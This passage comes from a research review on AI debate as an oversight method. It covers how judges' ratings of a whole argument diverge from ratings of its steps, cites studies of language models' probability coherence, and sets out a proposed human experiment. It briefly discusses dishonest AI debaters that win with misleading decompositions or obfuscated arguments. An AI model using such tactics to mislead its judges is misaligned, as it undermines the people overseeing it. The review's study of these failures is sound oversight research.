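The table shows how much higher the judge's score was with debate. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

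| Debater and judge | Change in score with debate | Checked, with consultant | Checked, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

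Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairs of models. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case from each group. In one, a program had to build a tree, a branching network of n points, so that the sizes of its branches added up to a given total. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that three points can't give a total of 3 because the minimum is 5, the judge checked this and rejected the program.

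In the other case, a program gave the wrong result for an input of 0, and the critic said so. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but its row for 0 relied on a special rule that was not in the program. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

The first judge changed its verdict because it learned something new, so the change isn't evidence of inconsistency. In the second case, a mistake about one small part supported a mistaken verdict on the whole. The two verdicts agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

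For the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases when the researchers removed every round after the critic's first objection. The benefit therefore came from a single well-chosen objection. The experiment provides little evidence about debates that narrow a claim over several rounds, and its judges did not rate subclaims.

### Scoring an answer whole or claim by claim

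In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested whether model judges do better when they break an answer into claims before assessing it. The models were given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the reference fully supported the candidate, partly supported it or did not support it. A candidate that left out part of the reference answer counted as only partly supported, even if everything it said was correct.

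On one set of questions, half of the candidates were incomplete in this way. GPT-4.1 recognised the following shares of them:

| How the judge worked | Incomplete answers recognised |
|---|---|
| Checked each claim in the candidate answer | 16% |
| Assessed the candidate answer as a whole | 46.5% |
| Checked whether the candidate covered each claim in the reference | 87% |

Checking each claim in an incomplete answer can't reveal what is missing. Ought's judges similarly overlooked missing evidence. On questions where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, checking an answer's claims individually did at least as well as assessing the whole answer, because the wrong answers contained a false claim.

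Zhang's results also depend on what counts as a correct verdict. She was more lenient about omissions when she labelled 60 answers herself, and against those labels, checking the candidate's claims was slightly more accurate than assessing the whole answer. The experiment measured accuracy, not consistency, but it shows how a bad decomposition can create an apparent gap between judgments of the whole and its parts. For example, a model can accept every claim in an answer and still call the answer incomplete without contradicting itself.

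### Do language models' probabilities add up?

Researchers have applied several of the psychologists' tests to language models, usually without relying on famous examples such as Linda, which models may recognise from their training data. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) makes the Linda puzzle trivial by stating in the description that she is active in the feminist movement. The paper gives examples of models reasoning incorrectly about altered puzzles, including one from OpenAI's o1.

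*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* instead used 24 pairs of events, such as "rainy" and "cold", and asked four models from 2023 about each event and their combinations. Sums of the models' answers that should equal zero deviated from it in the same pattern as people's, with larger deviations where the noise model leaves more d terms uncancelled. The larger models in each family deviated less. The similarity to people's pattern is weak evidence that models think like people, because a model that answered 50% to every question would also produce that pattern.

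Large inconsistencies were still common in 2024. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as inconsistent if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to a statement and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the upper or lower limit for "A and B" in about a quarter of cases. It broke the chain rule in 41% of cases on one set of questions and 66% on another. A test for conjunction fallacies alone would therefore have missed many of its errors.

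Such errors also occur in newer models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and anyone else a 55% chance. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas region on a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. These examples don't show how often such errors occur.

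Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested additivity and unpacking directly. They used 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, one sentence might imply a second, contradict it or do neither. The models were Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities instead of text. If we call the labels X, Y and Z, "not X" means the same as "Y or Z", and averaged over all three labels its probability must be 67%. The models' averages were:

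| What the model rated | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| "Not X" | 67% | 50% |
| "Y or Z" | 62% | 43% |
| "Y" and "Z" separately, added together | 76% | 48% |

Jev's separate ratings add up to too high a total, as people's usually do. But listing the two alternatives in a single question lowered its rating, whereas support theory predicts an increase. The same model can therefore be biased in opposite directions, depending on whether it rates a list once or each item separately. This is a limited test of unpacking because every question also defined all three labels, so the list added no possibilities that weren't already in the question.

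The figures for Qwen come from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. By this measure, its ratings of a statement and its opposite added up to 74% on average. When the researchers asked it to write down a probability instead, the total was 105%. Anyone measuring a model judge's gap would have to decide which method gives its rating, since the choice can reverse the direction of the error.

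Training can make a model more accurate but less consistent. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) reports that training an image-recognition model on correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and raised a measure of its inconsistency from 14.8 to 19.3. The model became more confident about each question separately. It often gave almost no probability to a combined option it had not chosen, even when it gave more probability to the parts of that option.

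### A direct test on compound claims

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) comes closest to measuring the decomposition gap in current models. Potash gave seven models evidence about an uncertain claim and asked for the probability of the claim, the probability of something it depended on, and the probability of the claim if that dependency were true and if it were false. Each question was a separate request with the same evidence, so the model had no access to its other answers. Potash then combined the answers using the rule for supported claims and compared the result with the direct rating.

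Some of the claims were compound. Each factual claim in Potash was true only if all of its two to five subclaims were true, and a model replaced the names with invented ones so that nobody could answer from memory. The evidence was a set of reports on the subclaims from sources that were sometimes wrong. One claim was that an invented publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes an author who writes about the Cold War and other subjects. Given the reports, the subclaim that it publishes this author has a probability of 48.7%, and if that subclaim is true, the whole claim has a probability of 93.9%. Because the whole claim is false if the subclaim is false, the chain rule gives the whole claim a probability of about 46% (0.487 × 0.939).

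Potash measured gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probabilities are near 50%. The table covers every type of evidence he tested except tables of cause and effect. A positive direction means the model rated the whole higher than its parts implied.

| Model | Average size of gap | Average direction | Did a gap persist when the wording changed? |
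|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 | Yes, but small |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 | Not detected |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 | Not detected |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 | Not detected |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 | Yes |

The two most consistent models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Gaps were largest for compound claims when the evidence used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. The average size of the gap in these cases was 0.80 for Haiku, or roughly 20 percentage points near 50%, and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

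Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. Gemini and GLM had gaps of the same average size, but GLM's mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps often stayed on the same side of zero. Because they also differed from item to item, subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not remove them.

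People usually overrate compound claims relative to their parts, and Haiku and DeepSeek leaned the same way. Gemini leaned the other way by 0.32, or about 8 percentage points near 50%, on compound claims with evidence given in words. The models therefore don't share one bias that researchers could assume in advance. But these averages don't isolate errors about conjunctions, because only half of the comparisons for compound claims split them by a subclaim, as in the publisher example, and the rest split them by whether a source was reliable.

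More reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 wrote the least before answering, about 400 to 500 tokens (pieces of words) per question, while DeepSeek wrote nearly 17,000. When a model wrote more for one wording of a question than for another, its gap was no smaller on average.

In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. For debate, it is more useful to know which answer to trust, and this varied between models. When the gap was larger than 0.5, the probability implied by the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Haiku. A debate protocol that always trusted the parts would have made Gemini's verdicts on these questions more accurate and Haiku's less accurate.

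## How could an experiment measure the gap?

Potash kept a language model's answers apart by asking each question in a separate request. Human judges remember their earlier answers, so an experimenter who wants independent ratings of a claim and its parts has to get them from different people. That takes many judges, and it can produce a false gap in several ways.

The design described here is a proposal that nobody has run. Its numbers are invented unless they come from a named study.

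### One file of evidence, five kinds of question

Every judge reads the same file. It contains a claim, a five-step argument for the claim, the evidence for each step, and a sheet listing the kinds of flaw that such arguments can have. A computer then assigns each judge at random to one of five groups:

| Group | What the judge rates |
|---|---|
| Whole | All five steps are sound |
| Opposite | At least one step is flawed |
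| One step | One step is sound, assuming the earlier ones are |
| First flaw | One particular step is the first flawed one |
| Steps, then whole | Each step, assuming the earlier ones are sound, and then the whole |

The experimenters split the "one step" and "first flaw" groups into five subgroups each, one for each step. To calculate the gap, they multiply the average ratings from the five "one step" subgroups together and subtract the product from the "whole" group's average rating.

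A judge who rates only step 4 still reads the entire file. In factored evaluation she would see only that step, but then a gap could come from differences in what the judges had read, as in Ought's experiment. The experimenters could add a group that sees step 4 alone. Comparing its ratings with those of judges who read everything would show how much hiding the context changes the ratings.

### Separate groups or the same judge?

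*Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) describes experiments in economics and psychology that compared asking separate groups with asking the same people repeatedly. The results sometimes matched and sometimes differed. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* notes that many researchers would always choose separate groups, and argues that they should weigh the advantages of each approach.

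For the decomposition gap, separate groups show what judges think when nothing prompts them to compare the whole with its parts. Rating the steps first prompts judges in the "steps, then whole" group to make that comparison. A judge who has just rated five steps at 90% each may realise that her first impression of the whole was too high. She may also multiply the ratings, get 59%, and write that down without believing it.

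Suppose the "whole" group averages 80%, the steps imply 59%, and judges who rate the steps first then give the whole 65%. Rating the steps first has removed 15 points of the 21-point gap. To find out whether these judges changed their minds or just made their answers agree, the experimenters could give some of them another task between the two ratings and hide their earlier numbers. Brenner and Koehler did something similar when they asked people to rate one Oscar-nominated film's chances, then how entertaining or moving it was, and only then to consider the other films. If the 15-point change shrinks after such a break, much of it probably came from judges trying to look consistent.

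The order of the questions also matters, because a judge who has already given the whole argument 80% can make her answers agree by rating each of the five steps at about 96% (0.96^5 is about 80%). Of the judges who answer every question, half should start with the whole argument and half with the steps. If those who start with the whole rate the steps higher than the others do, the gap between one judge's answers doesn't reliably show what she would have said about either question alone.

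### What to ask about the parts

Parts that exclude one another are the easiest to combine, because their probabilities add. The "first flaw" question provides such parts, since only one step of an argument can be the first flawed step. A five-step argument either has a first flawed step or has no flaw, so the five ratings for a first flaw should add up to the rating from the "opposite" group.

Brenner and Koehler's Oscar experiment shows how to run this kind of comparison. Five groups each rated a different nominee before considering the others, and their average ratings for those films added up to 135%. A sixth group divided 100% among all five films. Comparing its answers with the first five groups' ratings shows where the excess came from. For example, *Titanic* got 77% from people who considered it first and 56% from the sixth group. For a debate, the equivalent group would divide 100%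 among the six possibilities.

The researchers kept 186 people and excluded another 54 whose answers didn't add up to 100%. Most of those excluded had misread the instructions. Exclusions like these are risky in a study of consistency, since they could remove the least consistent judges. An online form that displays the running total would prevent most of these exclusions.

"Step 3 is the first flawed step" is awkward to rate, and a pilot study might find that judges misunderstand it. The experiment could instead use the conditional question given to the "one step" groups: "Suppose steps 1 and 2 are sound. How likely is step 3 to be sound?"

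If the claim is more than a statement that every step is sound, experimenters also need to ask the judges how likely the claim is if all the steps are sound, and how likely it is if at least one is flawed. Suppose the steps have a 59% chance of all being sound, and judges answer 95% and 40%. The implied probability of the claim is (0.59 × 0.95) + (0.41 × 0.40), or about 72%. If judges directly rate the claim at 80%, the gap is then about 8 points, instead of the 21 points found by comparing 80% with 59%.

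Judges may disagree about the link even when they agree about the steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Breaking up a larger question produces smaller questions like this one, which experts can still disagree about.

The experiment also needs an answer scale that limits rounding. In Costello and Watts's weather experiment, about 55% of answers were multiples of five. Rounding changes a single rating only slightly, but the error can become large when several ratings are multiplied. A judge who thinks each of five steps is 98% likely to be sound should give the whole about 90%. If she rounds each step down to 95%, her ratings multiply to 77%, and if she rounds each up to 100%, they multiply to 100%. For nearly certain steps, it would be better to ask how many out of 1,000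 similar steps would be flawed.

### Gaps that consistent judges can produce

Suppose an experimenter leaves out the words "assuming the earlier ones are" and asks only how likely each step is to be sound. A judge thinks there is an 8% chance that the programmers misread the specification, which would make all five steps wrong. She thinks that if they read it correctly, each step has an independent 2% chance of being flawed. She should then rate each step at 0.92 × 0.98, or about 90%, and the whole argument at 0.92 × 0.98^5, or about 83%.

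Multiplying her five ratings gives about 60%, so the experimenter would report a gap of more than 20 points even though the judge is perfectly consistent. The conditional questions avoid this error. Once she assumes that step 1 is sound, she knows that the programmers read the specification correctly, so she rates each later step at 98%. The product is 0.90 × 0.98^4, which is again 83%.

Assuming independence can also make a claim look too likely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of this in safety assessments that combine several pieces of research. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. All three miss it 0.8% of the time if their failures are independent, but could all miss it 20% of the time if they share a blind spot.

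Even with conditional questions, differences between judges can create a gap in the averages. Suppose half of the judges give each of an argument's five steps 100% and the whole argument 100%. The other half give each step 80%, assuming the earlier ones are sound, and the whole argument 33%. The average rating of each step is 90%, which implies 59% for the whole argument, but the average rating of the whole is 66%. Comparing one group's ratings of the steps with another group's ratings of the whole would therefore show a 7-point gap, even though every judge is consistent.

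This false gap arises because the average of several products differs from the product of the averages. Sums don't have this problem. With the same judges, the average ratings for the first flaw being in each of the five steps are 10%, 8%, 6.4%, 5.1% and 4.1%. They add up to 34%, which is also the average rating for "at least one step is flawed". This is the main reason to prefer parts that exclude one another, whose ratings can be added. When the experimenters have to multiply, they can estimate the false gap from the judges who rated every step. They multiply each judge's ratings, average the products, and compare the result with the product of the average ratings.

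Yes-or-no verdicts are riskier still. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court with three judges that must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

| | A: valid contract? | B: breach? | A and B: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
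| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose each judge is consistent, accepting "A and B" exactly when he accepts both A and B. One majority may still accept A, a different majority accept B, and a third majority reject "A and B". An experimenter who compared the majority verdicts would conclude that the judges had underrated "A and B". Since judges are predicted to overrate such claims, this effect could hide a real gap.

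In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. A majority accepts each condition, yet all three employees vote against the sacrifice. List and Pettit prove that no method of combining verdicts that meets a few modest requirements can always avoid such conflicts.

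Their theorem concerns verdicts, not degrees of confidence. The experimenters should therefore ask judges for probabilities first, and then ask for a verdict only when testing a prediction about verdicts.

### Arguments with known answers

To learn whether a gap comes from the judges' ratings of the whole argument or of its steps, the experimenters need arguments whose soundness they can check. Arguments about short computer programs would work, because the experimenters can run the code. Suppose judges give 100 such arguments an average 80% chance of being sound, while their ratings of the steps imply 59%. If 60 turn out to be sound, the judges overrated the whole arguments, and if 80 do, they underrated the steps.

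Scoring each probability by its squared distance from the truth makes the comparison precise. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every argument gets the same two figures:

| Sound arguments out of 100 | Score for 80% (the whole) | Score for 59% (implied by the steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Lower scores are better, so the steps are the better guide in the first case and the whole is in the second.

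The judges also need to know roughly how many of the arguments are sound. A judge who is used to careful work will look overconfident if the experimenters have secretly planted flaws in half the arguments. Each argument should appear equally often in every group, so that no group gets an easier set. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* similarly balanced true and false claims between debate and consultancy.

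Using questions with known answers would also let the experiment test a basic assumption of debate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each part correctly more easily than the whole. That may not be enough when they have to judge every part correctly. If judges give the right verdict on each of five steps 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they get all five right only 77% of the time, which is worse than judging the whole directly and being right 80% of the time.

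### Adding debaters

An experiment could use *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) as a template. In that study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One statement in each pair was true and the other false. Each debater took three turns of up to 100 words. Each human judge read only one debate, and chose a statement both before and after reading it.

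Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate and judged alone, but did not improve among people who questioned a single consultant. The judges rated whole claims but not the parts of an argument.

Carro and colleagues' design would need two changes. First, judges would have to report probabilities. The researchers asked them how confident they were in the statement they had chosen, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). Someone who is not at all confident in a choice between two statements presumably gives each about 50%, so these answers are not probabilities. Of the judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 after a debate, 75% were right. Second, the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, and an experiment that relies on known answers would need that check.

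The proposed experiment would vary four things:

- **Format.** Half of the judges read a recorded debate. The other half read a memo that makes the same points without naming any speakers. If the second half read nothing, the debate would differ from the alternative in both its format and its information.
- **Number of steps.** The same argument appears in two, five or eight steps. If the whole argument is 59% likely to be sound, equally strong steps should get 77% each when there are two and 94% each when there are eight. Judges who don't raise their ratings enough will have a larger gap for the longer version.
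- **Author of the decomposition.** A neutral researcher, an honest debater or a dishonest one divides the argument into steps.
- **Listed flaws.** The question mentions no flaws, three typical ones or three far-fetched ones. All of them are on the sheet that every judge has read, so the list adds no information. A separate group first rates how typical and how likely each flaw is.

The defender and the critic should each divide every argument into steps. If only defenders did this, honest debaters would always divide arguments for true claims and dishonest debaters would always divide arguments for false ones, so a difference between the two groups could come from the claims rather than from the debaters' honesty. Having both sides do it gives an honest defender and a dishonest critic for every true claim, and a dishonest defender and an honest critic for every false one. Experts should also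 check that each set of steps settles the claim, since dishonest debaters have won with steps that did not.

Carro and colleagues also combined their judges' verdicts by majority vote, which was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards. Voting may therefore be a good way to decide between two statements, but voting on each step of an argument would recreate the paradox of the three-judge court.

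The same materials could provide the human tests of stability that UK AISI has called for. For example, the experimenters could weaken the evidence for one step just enough to lower its rating from 90% to 85%. If the other four steps stay at 90%, the rating for the whole claim should fall from 59% to 56%. A fall of 20 points would show that judges' impressions of the whole are much less stable than the chain rule implies.

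### Separating bias from noise

Asking the same judges the same question a week later would show how much of each judge's gap is random. If one judge's gap went from 30 points to 5 and another's went from 10 to 35, the average would be 20 both times, but a single measurement would be a poor estimate of either judge's usual gap. If each judge's gap instead stayed near 20, correcting individual judges would be more realistic.

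A stable average doesn't rule out noise as the cause, because misremembered cases pull ratings towards 50% every time. To estimate that pull, some judges can rate five statements about the first two steps: "step 1 is sound", "step 2 is sound", "both are sound", "at least one is sound" and "step 1 is sound but step 2 is flawed". Costello and Watts expect noise to cancel when the third and fourth ratings are subtracted from the sum of the first two, so the result should average zero. The third and fifth ratings added together, minus the first, should average d, the noise rate in their model.

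If the estimate of d is 0.1, noise alone would produce a gap of about 20 points for five independent steps at 90%. If the observed gap is 35 points, some other cause, such as averaging, would have to account for the remaining 15. If the observed gap is about 20 points, the noise model passes a demanding test, because the experimenters estimated d from different questions.

Such sums are useful only when averaged over many answers. In the weather experiment, the sum that should be zero had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 27 points. Even an average of exactly zero would not prove that noise caused the gap, since some forms of weighted averaging also give zero. Crupi and Tentori criticize the inference from sums that cancel to the claim that noise explains well-known biases.

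Asking about opposite statements can expose another bias, which is that some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. Multiplying the ratings of the steps magnifies this bias. Suppose it adds 5 points to every answer, and the correct rating for each of five steps is 90%. If the question asks whether each step is sound, judges say 95%, which implies 77% for the whole. If it asks whether each step is flawed, they say 15%, which means 85% sound and implies 44% for the whole. The experimenters should use each wording for half of the judges. Averaging the 95% and 85% then gives 90% for each step, and the product is 59%, the same as without the bias.

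### How many judges?

The spread of the answers determines how many judges the experiment needs. In the Oscar experiment, the ratings of *Titanic* by people who considered it first had a standard deviation of about 26 points, so 25 is a reasonable planning figure. Suppose the experimenters want to compare two groups that differ by 5 points. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, called 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of judges in each group is

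n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 392

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many judges.

The gap takes more judges because it depends on several averages. If one of five steps at 90% gets a rating 1 point too high, the product rises by 0.9^4, or 0.66 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so five of them together are typically √5 times as large as one. The standard error of the product, which is its typical error due to chance, is therefore √5 × 0.66, or about 1.47 times that of a single average. Adding the error in the rating of the whole gives these requirements:

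| Gap to detect | Judges per question | Total for the whole and five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 39 | 234 |
| 10 points | 155 | 930 |
| 5 points | 619 | 3,714 |

These totals are probably too high. Ratings near 0% or 100% have less room to vary, and in the Oscar experiment the standard deviation was about 10 to 13 points for films that people rated between 8% and 15%. If the standard deviation is 12 points for steps rated near 90% and 25 points for the whole, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 294 judges per question.

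For comparison, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for their entire study. They calculated that they needed at least 20 people in each of ten groups to detect a medium-sized effect. If 507 judges were spread evenly over six questions, with a standard deviation of 25 points on each, an experiment could reliably detect a gap of about 14 points or more. It could detect the 21-point gap in the earlier example, but it could not reliably detect a subtle one.

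Asking the same people every question requires far fewer people. If a four-rating sum has a standard deviation of 27 points, as in the weather experiment, 231 independent values of that sum are enough to detect a 5-point departure from zero. Four separate groups would need about 785 people each. This is a good reason to include some judges who answer every question, even though they may force their answers to agree.

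Separate groups require fewer judges if each judge considers several arguments and answers one question about each. She might rate the whole of one argument, step 3 of another and the opposite of a third. Her answers will be correlated, because some people give high ratings to everything. If the correlation is 0.2, six answers from one judge give as precise an estimate of an average as three answers from different people.

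Adding judges can't make up for having too few arguments. If the true gap varies from one argument to another with a standard deviation of 15 points, experimenters would need about 71 arguments to detect an average gap of 5 points, even if they measured every gap perfectly. With ten arguments, they could reliably detect only an average gap of 13 points or more, and a smaller one might reflect their choice of topics.

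The four variations in the debate experiment create 2 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 54, versions of each argument. The experimenters can pool judges across versions, so they don't need 392 judges for each one, which would be 21,168 people for a single question. To find the overall effect of debate on a rating, for example, they can compare everyone who read a debate with everyone who read a memo, which takes 784 judges. Testing whether debate helps more with a neutral decomposition than with a dishonest one takes about four times as many, because the experimenters would be comparing two differences.

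A sensible first experiment would leave out debaters and use a neutral decomposition into two or eight steps, with the other variations added only if a gap appears. UK AISI similarly calls for small trials in its agenda to improve the design of later studies. The experimenters should register their main comparisons in advance, since Ought's accuracy depended heavily on settings it chose after seeing the data.

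### What Ought's data could show

Ought published its arguments, ratings and judges' written explanations, so researchers could analyze them before recruiting anyone. This would be most useful for improving the figure used to plan the experiment. The data include about seven ratings per step, which show how much judges disagree about the same step and how much steps differ from one another.

Researchers could also compare ways of combining the ratings, such as the weakest-link rule, multiplying, or averaging. To avoid overfitting, they could choose the best settings using half of the 49 arguments and test them on the other half. An accuracy of 65% on 49 arguments has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between 65% and 69% could easily be chance.

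A reanalysis of Ought's ratings could not measure the decomposition gap, because the judges saw different evidence and never rated the main claim assuming that a subclaim was false. Ought also asked about each subclaim without assuming that the others were true, so the ratings narrow down the main claim's probability even less than they would if the subclaims were independent.

The arguments would also be a poor sample of what debaters produce. Ought's staff wrote the claims knowing the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suited an argument with subclaims. Some judges rated several steps of the same argument, though Ought asked them to report this and excluded the ratings it knew were affected.

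It would be better to show new judges a complete argument from the material, with every subclaim and quote, and randomly assign them the questions in the proposed design. This would supply the missing ratings without requiring 49 new arguments, but the results would still apply only to short arguments about film reviews.

### Which results would count for or against each prediction?

An experiment can miss a gap that exists, so the experimenters should decide before collecting data what size of gap would be too small to matter, such as 5 points. The prediction of a positive gap then fails if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 5 points. With 619 judges per question and a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. A measured gap of 1 point would therefore count against the prediction, while a gap of 3 points would be inconclusive.

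Testing the second prediction takes an extra group that accepts or rejects each step. The fifth takes debates in which exactly one side is right, and the sixth takes claims that are true if any one of several supports holds. The table shows which results would decide each prediction:

| Prediction | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judges overrate arguments with many steps | The whole gets a higher rating than the steps imply, and the gap is larger for eight steps than for two | The gap is negligible, or no larger for eight steps |
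| 2. Approving each step lets weak arguments through | Arguments that pass every step are sound less often when split into eight steps than into two | They are sound equally often, because judges demand more of each step |
| 3. Judges give too little weight to an error nobody can locate | "At least one step is flawed" gets less than the total of the ratings for a first flaw | It gets at least as much as that total |
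| 4. Listing far-fetched flaws can make an argument look stronger | The argument's rating rises when the question lists flaws that judges find unusual and unlikely, even if a computer chose them at random | The rating stays the same or falls |
| 5. Verdicts between two debaters look consistent | Separate groups' ratings of "A is right" and "B is right" add up to about 100% | The total is consistently well above 100%, or consistently well below it |
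| 6. Listing alternative supports helps a claim | The claim's rating rises when the question lists strong supports that judges have already read about | The rating stays the same or falls |

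## Can a debate protocol reduce or tolerate the gap?

Some debate rules remove particular causes of the decomposition gap, and others can keep a verdict correct despite some human errors. None of them stops people from overrating long checklists. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs and from studies of people who forecast events or answered factual questions, not from measurements of debate judges.

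### Answers that assume the earlier ones

An honest debater may know that two claims can't both be true without knowing which one is false. She can give the first a probability of 50% and then, assuming it is true, give the second 0%, instead of giving each 50% on its own. Barnes and Christiano turned this into a rule that when one debater poses a series of questions, both debaters must answer each one assuming the first debater's earlier answers are right.

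This rule deals with parts that depend on one another, but it doesn't make people multiply the probabilities. Most of Irvine's mock jurors averaged them even when they knew the elements were independent. The rule also doesn't remove the pull towards 50% that the Bayesian sampler predicts for conditional ratings.

A conditional answer is also hard to check when its condition is false. Suppose exactly one step of a ten-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which. The honest debater should give step 1 a 90% chance of being sound, step 2 an 89% chance if step 1 is sound, and so on, down to 50% for step 9 and 0% for step 10 if all the earlier steps are sound. But a judge who examines step 10 by itself will find it sound nine times out of ten, and the debater's 0% will then look wrong.

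*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol in which a debater states the probability of each new step of a computation given the steps so far. The earlier steps are already on record, so nobody has to imagine them.

In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts and another, the estimator, rates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the estimator to describe every dependence between the parts by giving a joint distribution, which is a probability for each combination of true and false answers. Five parts have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024. The computing power that the estimator needs in their proof grows even faster, in proportion to q × 2^(3q) for q parts, so going from five parts to ten multiplies it by about 65,000. Two groups of five would need much less computing power but would add a level to the debate. Either arrangement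 makes the AI's probabilities consistent but does not do the same for a person's.

### Describing both sides in equal detail

Redelmeier and colleagues suggested comparing possibilities in similar detail, but this remedy was untested, and they warned that no simple method eliminates the unpacking effect.

Brenner and Koehler's Oscar experiment comes close to testing whether a debate protocol can reduce the gap. When people considered the five films side by side, their rating of *Titanic* fell by 21 points and the ratings no longer totalled more than 100%, though the instructions guaranteed that total. The lower rating was not clearly more accurate, since *Titanic* won.

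A critic facing an obfuscated argument may have nothing specific to describe, so the two debaters may not supply equal detail. Requiring lists of equal length wouldn't be enough, because two lists of three winning numbers received different ratings in the lottery-ticket experiment.

Equal detail could also introduce a bias. Suppose the evidence justifies a 2% chance of a flaw, and the question lists five ways for the argument to be flawed and five ways for it to be sound. A judge who gives 20% of the weight to an equal split across the ten possibilities, as in the earlier example of partition dependence, and the rest to the evidence would put the chance of a flaw at about 12% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%).

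### Moving ratings to the nearest consistent set

Researchers can also repair inconsistent ratings after collecting them. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed replacing them with the set of consistent probabilities that minimises

sum of (new rating − old rating)²

The judge gives "at least one of the five steps is flawed" 20%, but her ratings of each step being the first flawed one add up to 41%. The nearest consistent set of ratings raises the whole by 3.5 points and lowers each of the five parts by 3.5 points, so the whole and the sum of the parts are both 23.5%. That leaves a 76.5% rating that the argument has no flawed step, so the company in the earlier example would still release its software change.

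The rating of the whole changes so little because the method treats every rating as equally reliable. With n mutually exclusive parts, that rating normally changes by only 1/(n + 1) of the gap. A debater who benefits from the judge's overall impression therefore has a reason to split the argument into more parts.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues explain in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* when the method is statistically justified. If a judge's ratings are consistent probabilities plus random noise, the consistent set nearest to those ratings is the most likely original. A shared tendency to overrate the whole violates that assumption.

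They also proved that the correction never increases the total squared error, whatever turns out to be true. But it can make an individual rating worse. The physicians rated the heart attack patient's possible outcomes, starting with death in hospital, at 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. The correction would change these ratings to 0%, 9%, 38% and 52%. If the patient dies in hospital, the total squared error falls from 1.59 to 1.43, even though the rating for that outcome has dropped from 14% to 0%.

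Predd and colleagues tested the method on forecasts by five groups of 17 to 47 people. Each person rated 34 events, of which 24 were combinations such as "A and B" or "A or B". The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better:

| Subject of the forecasts | Uncorrected | Each person corrected separately | Simple group average | Whole group corrected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
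| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
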